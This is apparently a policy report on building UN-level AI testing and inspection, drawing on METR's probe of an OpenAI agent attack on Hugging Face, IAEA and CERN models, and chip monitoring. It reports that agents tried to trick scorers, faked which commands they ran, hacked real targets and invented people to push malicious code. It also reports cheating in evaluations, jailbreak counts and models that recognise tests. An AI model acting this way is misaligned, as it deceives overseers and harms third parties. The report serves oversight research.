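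The Panel used "loss of control" to mean that people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. It did not estimate how likely a severe case is, but added that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It reviewed practices that governments might copy from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but in keeping with its mandate it made no recommendations.

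### What METR could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and its unedited written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to search the material.

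With this access, the investigators could examine why the agents had attacked. The Decoder had earlier reported that the goal was to steal test solutions. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that most had attacked to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Securing the answers would prevent theft, but it would not stop an agent that has learned to make a failed test look like a pass.

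The investigators also found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. These were small trials and easy to notice, but somebody working from a company's summary would have had no way to know about them. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a post about the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. A reader of the Panel's press release, which warns about agents that conceal their actions, could easily miss this.

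METR could also return to OpenAI with questions. After the first visit, it questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited it back. After the second, it noted that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set. On the third, the investigators discovered that a label they had taken for a project stage was the name of an agent. The Panel could use these findings once METR had published them, but it could not have made or checked them itself.

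METR's access had narrow limits, however. OpenAI set the period and agreed to seven questions, which left much of the incident unexamined.

| Question | Who held the main evidence | Did METR examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part between 7 and 13 July | OpenAI | Yes, with small gaps in the data |
| Why they attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Yes, through their written reasoning |
| What agents had done during training since May | OpenAI | No |
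| Whether training had encouraged the behaviour | OpenAI | No |
| How far agents got into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | No |
| Whether OpenAI's repairs will work | OpenAI | No |

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. There was so much material that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". It relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One participant in the discussion called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

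The Panel depended mainly on OpenAI for the questions that METR left out. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August and had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Outsiders therefore saw some of the evidence, but they were advisers to the company under investigation.

The question about training is the most important, because the Panel's more serious conclusion is about training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that it had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received full credit. Companies seldom invent admissions like this, and other research supports the general point. But the admission doesn't establish how often OpenAI rewarded this behavior or how much that contributed to the attack in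 July.

### An argument that reading cannot settle

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the Panel's emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical route because the company had given agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules. They see this as a failure of security and oversight, with ordinary corporate liability as the remedy. They also warn against reading motives into a language model's text. The Panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the group.

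The critics are right that OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on what goes on inside a model. But their account and the Panel's lead to different expectations about the next model, and an experiment could help show which is right. An evaluator would rerun the same model in a more secure environment, on tasks it can solve, and compare it with a copy saved before the training that rewarded exploits. If the model stopped cheating once it could solve the tasks, the test's design would be mostly to blame. If it kept cheating and the earlier copy behaved better, the Panel's worry about training would be much better supported.

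METR could not run that experiment because it had no access to the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

A UN laboratory might not have done better. OpenAI described the model as an internal prototype that it did not intend to release. The example unit would test new frontier models as developers supply them, so it would not have received this one. The unit would need access to internal systems as well as finished products to examine an incident of this kind. METR's figures suggest that one investigation of similar size a year would add around $400,000 to the unit's annual costs for model use, excluding salaries.

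### Disputes over the Panel's independence

In June, before either publication, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* described the Panel's political difficulty. Tony Oweke, who wrote it and had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, argued that governments listen to bodies that respond to their concerns, but scientists lose credibility if governments can influence what they write. Developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide the Panel on administration, and richer countries fiercely opposed it. The resolution left the procedure vague because states could not agree. States had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET alone, although that office now coordinates it.

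The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration also objected to "the nontransparent way" the members were chosen and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Guterres replied that ITU, ODET and UNESCO had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He reasonably addressed the size of the search but explained little about why these 40 people were chosen.

Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested putting companies in a separate advisory council and allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. The resolution contains neither rule and relies instead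 on disclosure, which candidates must make when nominated and keep up to date.

Four days after the brief on Hugging Face came out, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported for Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response. That does not amount to admitting that money shaped the findings, and the resolution already provides for conflicts by requiring members to disclose them. But Tucker and colleagues had found in July that the Panel published no individual declarations, so outsiders cannot judge how serious a conflict is. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the Panel could do the same without a new resolution.

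It is also unclear which way a conflict of interest would bias the findings. The brief embarrassed OpenAI, which counts against a simple explanation of industry capture. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that talk of uncontrollable agents hypes the models and draws attention away from the companies' conduct.

A testing arm would ease one of these problems, because first-hand results would make the Panel less dependent on developers' claims and let it answer critics by showing how it had reached a finding. But testing would make several other problems worse. Anyone can now read the papers the Panel cites and dispute its interpretation. If its evidence included confidential test results, readers would have to trust the people who had seen them. Conflicts of interest would also matter much more, for example if a Panel member worked for a competitor of the company being tested.

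METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A UN tester that relied on invitations would have the same worry, and would also have to consider donors and member states. The example unit, with six places a year, would have to leave some models out, and the US or Chinese government could treat each choice as political unless the unit followed a published rule. These are reasons to keep a testing team separate from the Panel, with its own staff and conflict-of-interest rules, and to let the Panel assess the team's published results as it would anyone else's.

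### How far the IPCC comparison holds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no weather stations, yet governments treat its reports as the standard account of climate science. This precedent suggests that the AI panel needs better procedures and more time rather than machines. Most of its seven subjects suit this approach well. Economists can study AI's effect on employment, and teachers its effect on pupils, without a developer's permission. Even when good tests exist, the panel needs to synthesise the results, since one result seldom settles a question. The AI panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

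The AI panel also has the advantage of speed. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel published its brief 26 days after METR's report, without government approval. But, as Oweke observed, this speed means that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

The comparison with the IPCC fails because the two bodies do not have the same access to evidence. Public institutions in many countries measure the climate and publish their findings, so the IPCC can compare records that no single interest controls. For an unreleased AI model, the only records may be held by the company that built it. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that even the EU's AI Act probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the episode, because the law exempts testing before a product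 reaches the market. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, but the UN's scientific panel can only request documents.

The Panel could not have written the same brief if OpenAI had disclosed nothing and given investigators no access, because it would have had Hugging Face's account of an intrusion and very little about the agents' reasoning. A reviewer can partly correct for bias in published studies by comparing them or looking for gaps, but not for a study that nobody outside a company knows about.

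The Panel could make the limits of its evidence clearer by stating, for each major claim, who produced the data, who outside the company had examined it and what they were not allowed to examine. In the September brief, this would have shown readers that outsiders had checked the figures on the attack and that the evidence about OpenAI's training came chiefly from OpenAI. The Panel could do this without new powers, but it would need the Assembly's agreement for a right to question developers and receive answers. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during its review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

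## Agencies modelled on the IAEA or CERN

Unlike the Panel's sources, a body with a right to inspect would not have to wait for a company to invite it. People who want such a body for AI usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Others point to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share machines that none of them would build alone. The two models suit different tasks, because an inspectorate checks what other people have done, while a shared laboratory like CERN builds and studies things itself and has no inspection role.

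### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN General Assembly. It has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff, according to *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026). It is not formally part of the UN system and has its own budget and a Board of Governors drawn from its members.

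The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, begin with an agreement that gives the agency a legal right to inspect a state's nuclear activities. The state then declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare each building with its design, install cameras and put seals on containers and equipment so that they can see whether anyone has opened them. They return to count the material, read the operating records and take samples. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, describes the core of the process as comparing what inspectors observe with what the state has declared. The agency also studies satellite images and trade data for signs of undeclared facilities.

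Some plants handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors cannot count item by item. Instead, they compare the amount the plant should hold with the amount they measure. Suppose a plant held 100 kg of plutonium at the last inventory and has since received 40 kg and shipped 35 kg. It should now hold 105 kg. If the inspectors measure 104.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. If the measurements have a standard error of 0.4 kg, chance could easily explain that gap, but not a gap of 4 kg.

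The IAEA decides where to focus its inspections by estimating how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each route. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) classifies a route of two years or less as "near term", and the agency inspects shorter routes more often.

Samples go to the agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, or to another member of a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories, some in the United States, Russia and China. Half of the Seibersdorf laboratory measures nuclear material to check a state's accounts, and the other half examines environmental samples, such as dust, for traces of undeclared activity. If the evidence suggests that a state has broken its agreement, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

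Iran shows how much an agency like the IAEA depends on access. The IAEA (2026) stopped every inspection in the country in February because of the military conflict, and by June had resumed only a routine one at the Bushehr power station. According to a document before its Board, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, which the IAEA (2026) treated as a question of compliance in itself. The agency had a legal right to inspect, a laboratory and the ability to report directly to the Security Council, which received its February report on Iran in parallel with the Board, but it still could not say where the uranium was.

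### What safeguards cost

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the agency's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. The IAEA reports that its safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023. Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at about 350, so well over half of the department probably does other work, such as analysing samples, maintaining cameras or studying images.

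In 2023 the department had €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in voluntary contributions, or about €224,000 per staff member, including equipment and travel. At that average, every ten people in the example unit would cost about €2.2 million a year. AI engineers would probably cost more than nuclear inspectors, and this estimate excludes the computers they would need to run models.

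The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024, an average of about 2.3 per site, or one every five months. Sensitive sites get far more attention, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits. But five months is long enough to train an AI model, so an AI inspectorate that relied on visits alone could miss an entire training run.

IAEA member states have been reluctant to pay for growth. They held the 2026 budget at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, although the agency's workload is increasing. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the contributions due for 2025, nearly a third, was still unpaid. The regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that new techniques depend heavily on money, equipment and expertise volunteered by states and other partners.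 It lists the 17 capabilities that most need such help, including better methods for checking enrichment plants. An AI agency funded the same way would have secure funds for visiting data centres but would have to ask donors to pay for new tests, which it would need more often than a nuclear agency does.

### From inspecting models to inspecting chips

Several academics, companies and world leaders, including Guterres and the Pope, proposed an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023 (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had suggested that an international authority should inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. But Belfield writes that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time, and the idea drew much criticism. It has kept its political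 appeal, and in September 2026 AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* reported a similar call.

Later designs give more detail, mostly about chips. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a monitoring system, modelled on the IAEA's, intended to make it possible to halt dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists verification methods and estimates how soon each would be ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training. The table's staff entries are inferences from the work inspectors would have to do.

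| Design | What inspectors would check | Technical staff needed | Would these checks test a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Companies' safety commitments, then data centres and their chips | Auditors, cryptographers, chip specialists | At first only through national AI institutes; perhaps later in data centres |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Customers of cloud services, key components, signals from chips, data centres | Hardware security engineers, investigators, satellite image analysts | No |
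| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chip factories and chip designs, among other things | Chip designers and testers | No |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | How owners use their chips | Chip and network engineers | No; they would detect banned training |

Belfield describes one method of inspecting chips that requires little knowledge of the model being trained. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A free chip can solve it in time, so one that doesn't may be busy with a training run that the company never reported. The auditor learns only whether the chip was busy, which protects the company's secrets but leaves the auditor unable to tell what the resulting model can do, such as whether it can break into a bank.

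The draft treaty relies on a difference between training a model and running one. Large-scale training spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while running a finished model for a customer takes far fewer chips at a time. The treaty body could therefore limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would severely slow large training runs but leave existing chatbots working. It could also restrict the numerical precision of calculations, since AI typically uses less precise numbers than a climate simulation does. However, training and use overlap, because developers also train models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly, and much of that work consists of running the model.

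Chip inspection also has to start at the factory, because a monitoring feature is no use if the manufacturer has left a way around it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors examine the chip designs, then test a few randomly selected chips to check that they match. It rates inspection of chip factories as highly feasible, and possible within a year.

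*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise considers inspections of data centres possible now, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It is less confident about catching a company trying to deceive. It cites a scheme with four levels of assurance, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring. The scheme's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

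Belfield's plan deals most with evaluation and starts with it. National AI institutes would test new models and agree on good methods, which a series of summits would turn into common standards. The agency would then begin with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and would try out inspections of data centres only in the last of five phases. Its inspectors would therefore have standards to check against. But the evaluators would stay in the national institutes, so a government that distrusts the American or British institute would gain little from the agency until the agency had its own testers.

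Belfield discusses a rival design by Trager and colleagues that would certify whole countries. Its International AI Organisation would check whether a government regulates its AI companies properly, much as the UN's aviation body checks national aviation authorities. It would need lawyers and auditors more than engineers. Because it would have to trust each government's testers, it offers even less to a country that wants an independent measurement.

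### Does AI have anything like uranium?

In its 2024 United Nations report, the Advisory Body questioned the nuclear comparison. It wrote that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, while AI is "an amorphous term" with a very wide range of uses. It also expected that AI-based weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

Belfield replies that making a model takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, even if the finished model is intangible. He calculated that, if trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much power as a city of a million people uses. The supply of chips is also easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear equipment. Many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods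 on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Inspectors could account for computing time much as they account for plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 6.5 million, the inspectors have to explain the other 700,000. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the chips could have performed about 10²⁴ operations in the unexplained hours (700,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴). Belfield gives 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. The unexplained computation is 1% of that, too little for such a training run, although similar gaps at many sites could add up.

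Counting chips works well for a treaty that limits training, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model is dangerous. Eight kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb whoever owns it, but two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, which makes any fixed threshold less reliable each year. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power. Counting chips also doesn't show who has a copy of an open-weight model.

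The Advisory Body is right that AI is easy to hide once someone has built it, but Belfield is talking about an earlier stage, and he is right that the largest models are hard to build in secret.

### Private companies and rapid change

The Advisory Body observed that states control much of the material and infrastructure for nuclear capability, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across industry and states. The private share matters less than it seems, because private firms run nuclear power stations too. The IAEA inspects them under agreements with states, which require the operators to keep accounts of their nuclear material and let inspectors in. A government could do the same with AI companies if it had a law that gave it access to their models. Belfield estimates that frontier regulation needs to cover only five to ten companies.

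Protecting companies' secrets is harder. An inspector who counts fuel rods learns little that a competitor could use, but someone who examines a model's weights or training methods may see the company's most valuable property. The IAEA has long experience of protecting confidential information, and Belfield proposes pilot projects to find inspection methods that reveal as little as possible. The puzzle for idle chips is one such method. Any test of what a model can do reveals more than that, because the tester has to use the model.

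The speed of change in AI is a more serious obstacle, and one that the nuclear model does not readily solve. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power stations, and that its powers grew over decades. AI standards could likewise begin modestly. But a method for measuring plutonium remains useful for years because the material does not change, whereas AI tests soon become too easy. When Belfield wrote his plan in September 2024, he expected institutes to start with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken. An agency that regards two years as the near term would have to work much faster to keep up.

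Critics have also argued that governments agreed about the dangers of nuclear weapons when they created the IAEA but have no such agreement about AI. Belfield thinks leading states agree more than the critics suppose, and that evaluations would supply evidence where they disagree. If he is right, evaluation has to come before an inspectorate, because states would need convincing test results to decide whether they want one.

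### What inspected countries get in return

The IAEA is based on what the Advisory Body called a "grand bargain". Countries accept inspections and promise not to make weapons, and in return they get help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. Noah Mayhew, a researcher in Vienna, told Di Sario that the two halves have always been "on the same footing". The agency expects to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, about three-quarters of what its regular budget provides for verification.

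An AI agency could offer countries computing power, training or access to models, but the strongest incentive Belfield proposes is access to chips. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. That might persuade Indonesia or Brazil to comply. It would not put much pressure on the United States, where most leading developers are based and which helps decide who else may buy advanced chips. China would be a harder case, since it wants imported chips but has its own developers and chip industry.

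The IAEA's most thorough inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers choose what to offer for inspection, so the agency's 2023 findings for them covered only selected facilities. This arrangement works tolerably well for stopping the spread of weapons to new countries, but it would be close to useless for frontier AI, because the models that most need testing are in the countries with the least reason to accept testing.

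An aviation model may offer more leverage. The Advisory Body noted that the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards carry weight because countries can restrict market access for those who ignore them. A group of countries could similarly refuse to let companies sell a model that had not passed an agreed test, and a developer might then volunteer for testing to keep its foreign customers. The Advisory Body had reservations about this comparison too, because civilian aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones and general-purpose AI is not. Sales restrictions would also not affect a model that a company used only internally.

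### A CERN for AI

CERN has about 25 member states, more than 2,500 staff and a budget of over a billion Swiss francs a year, more than twice the IAEA's regular budget. Thousands of visiting scientists use its particle accelerators while still employed by their own universities. The Advisory Body thought that CERN, which pools money, talent and infrastructure, was a better model than the IAEA for sharing the benefits of AI. It recalled that an early plan to pool nuclear fuel had not worked out as intended. But it saw limits to the comparison, since CERN does fundamental physics and AI needs "a more distributed approach". It still suggested that an eventual agreement on red lines for AI might include CERN-like commitments to pool resources for research.

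People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least two kinds of laboratory. One kind would build frontier models, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European version. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would start with a pilot project, grow as results came in and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. It would train models at facilities with extensive security controls and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. China would be unlikely to accept test results from such an alliance as impartial.

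The other kind of laboratory would study models without trying to build the best one. It would train smaller models for experiments, examine open-weight ones and develop methods that others could use. It could work with a small part of CERN's budget. By contrast, Belfield expected the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 to require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. At its present rate, CERN would take several decades to spend even one hundred billion.

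### Whether builders make good testers

Training models teaches skills that a tester needs. Someone who has trained a model knows how to adapt it further, which is one of the strongest ways to find out what it can do. A laboratory with its own models can also run experiments that outsiders can't. For example, it could compare copies of a model saved before and after training that rewarded cheating, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face attack. The laboratory could also train a model to hide an ability, give the model to evaluators who don't know what to look for, and record how often they find the ability, which is one of the best ways to check whether a test works.

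But these experiments work with modest models, and they cover only part of the job. A biologist has to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and someone who knows how attackers operate has to design the hacking exercise. A team can spend years making training faster without learning to do either. Building models also tends to push testing aside. When a new model is late, managers will be tempted to move engineers from evaluation to training, and the laboratory's reputation will depend more on its own model than on careful reports about other developers' models.

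Impartiality would be the greater problem. If the laboratory released a frontier model, it would compete with the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to show it an unreleased model, and a poor result for Google's model would look suspicious if the laboratory's own model did well. The IAEA has a milder conflict because it both promotes and inspects nuclear power, but it does not sell reactors. A shared laboratory could limit the conflict by publishing its methods, using its models only for research and having another institution test them, but it would do better not to build frontier models at all.

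### The parts that would help to test a model

The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf is the closest equivalent in either organization to a UN unit for testing AI models. It can measure a sample without relying on the state's own figures, just as an evaluator can run a model without relying on the developer's report. Inspectors obtain the samples under a treaty. An AI agency with strong inspection rights but no evaluation engineers would have to rely on the developer or a national institute to find out what a model could do. A laboratory without inspection rights could still test open-weight models and any others that companies agreed to share.

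Chip monitoring would let a tester know which large training runs have taken place. The unit could then ask why a company had used 10²⁶ operations and submitted no model. Monitoring might have led inspectors to ask about an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face incident, if the training run was large enough to notice. Inspectors could also check that a company had not continued training a model after the test. This verification work requires chip engineers, who would have to be recruited separately and could not replace people who know how to elicit a model's abilities.

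A testing body could usefully copy CERN's practice of letting visiting scientists use shared equipment while their home institutions pay them. Engineers from several national institutes could work on one set of private tests without any single government controlling the result. Sharing equipment matters less than sharing staff, because a small evaluation team can rent the compute it needs. A joint project to train frontier models would spend most of its money on computers that such a team would not need.

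A nuclear-style treaty could take years to negotiate, and the countries with the leading models might exempt themselves. States could set up a laboratory much sooner, with a budget closer to an IAEA department's than to CERN's. The laboratory would need developers' consent to test closed models until governments agreed on something stronger, but by then its staff would have tested several generations of models.

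## The tests a UN unit would run and the compute they need

Such a laboratory would spend most of the year repeating one procedure. The example unit, which would test six models for 30 days each, would have to start writing test tasks long before a model arrived, because nobody can write several hundred good ones in a month.

### Choosing a risk and writing the tasks

Each test needs a specific question, with an attacker, a target and a kind of help. For example, the unit could test whether someone with a year's experience could use the model to take over a small company's network, whereas "Can this model hack?" is too vague to test. The unit should also write down beforehand which result would make it warn governments, so that it knows what to do when the score comes in.

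The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to test for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, weak safeguards and effects on society. Building those tests took its staff thousands of hours. A UN unit could save some of that work by using Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, and the public tasks written for it. The unit would also need private tasks. It could license or borrow these from a national institute, but it would inherit any errors in them.

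The three risks need different kinds of task. Hacking exercises can be quite realistic. In biology, the unit could ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, or to plan a harmless experiment that takes the same skills as a dangerous one. A biologist would grade the answers, but the answers would give little evidence of whether a beginner could carry out the steps in a laboratory. To test for loss of control, evaluators give an agent a job and a chance to break the rules. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the rules more often than earlier OpenAI models in one such simulation, by planting malicious code in software that other people would install.

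Faulty tasks can make scores too low or too high. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on turning advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form and included 59 tasks that none of them solved. Such tasks may be too hard for the models or may contain mistakes, and someone has to work through them to find out which. Other tasks have unintended shortcuts. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. The evidence is usually in the transcript, where the right answer appears without the steps that should lead to it. Before the unit uses a task, an expert should solve it and a colleague should check it for shortcuts.

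### Containing a dangerous test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an experienced tester lost control of an exercise. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had separated the simulated computers from its other systems but left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

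AISI noticed the activity only three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Nobody had been monitoring the test live. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. As in the Hugging Face incident, some agents had reason to think they could not succeed within the rules, because AISI had set up their instructions wrongly. But others broke the rules even with correct instructions.

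A UN unit could keep copies of the necessary tools on a local server and cut off the internet. When it tests a closed model, one connection has to stay open because the model runs on the developer's computers. A filter should let the test software reach only the developer's address. If the unit runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can disconnect completely. In both cases, a monitoring program should stop a run as soon as an agent tries to leave the exercise, and a staff member should be on call. Even a harmless attack by an agent on a government ministry from a UN address might end the programme.

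Containment makes the test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model tested offline may do worse than it would for an attacker. AISI is now building controls that allow some connections and block others.

### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Once the environment is ready, the unit has to decide how long each attempt may last. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI results from 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The software showed the model whether it had succeeded, and the model could keep trying until it ran out of tokens.

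According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. With a limit below 30 million tokens, no model completed a longer exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of a skilled person's work to 14.

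An evaluator can tell that a token limit is too low by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the line is still rising at the limit, the model could probably have done more with a higher one. In hacking tests, each doubling of the limit raises the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last. The unit has to set a limit somewhere, and governments would learn more from the whole graph than from a single score. Some subjects don't need long attempts. On a set of difficult medical questions, every model's success rate levelled off within the usual limits.

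In a hacking test, testers can fairly tell a model whether it has succeeded, because an intruder knows whether he got in. Doing the same in a biology test would overstate the model's ability, because a beginner might not find out for weeks that a culture had failed.

Instructions also affect the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company asked its Mythos Preview model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. At first the model insisted that this was impossible and hardly tried. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, it rewrote its own working instructions and eventually found an attack at least 200 times faster. An evaluator who had accepted the first answer would have reported that the model could not improve the attack.

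A few attempts at a task give only a rough estimate of how often a model can succeed. A model that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, since a model with that rate would fail all five attempts about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ten straight failures lower that limit to 26%, and a hundred lower it to 3%. AISI has published a tool that repeats only the tasks whose results are still uncertain, which would save the unit some money.

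### Human performance and safeguards

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same test. AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience they require, from under a year to more than ten, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models first succeeded at expert tasks in 2025. Such comparisons can mislead if the people had less time or worse tools than the model, or if an expert only guessed how long a task would take.

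To judge misuse, the unit would ideally compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine. Suppose 12 of 30 succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 12 points (√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.115), so chance could explain it. A convincing trial needs several times as many people and would take more than 30 days. The unit could run one every year or two and rely on timed tests of experts in between.

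Safeguards need a separate test, in which evaluators try to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, all of which were vulnerable, and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. If all safeguards eventually fail, reporting that one has failed is not very informative, so the unit should report how many hours of skilled work were needed to break it and whether the same method works on other requests.

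Safeguards can also distort a test of ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company automatically passes many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models. A tester who used the public service and overlooked this could publish a weaker model's score under Fable's name. The unit should record which model answered each request and ask the developer for a version without these safeguards.

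### Models that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard these scores as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting.

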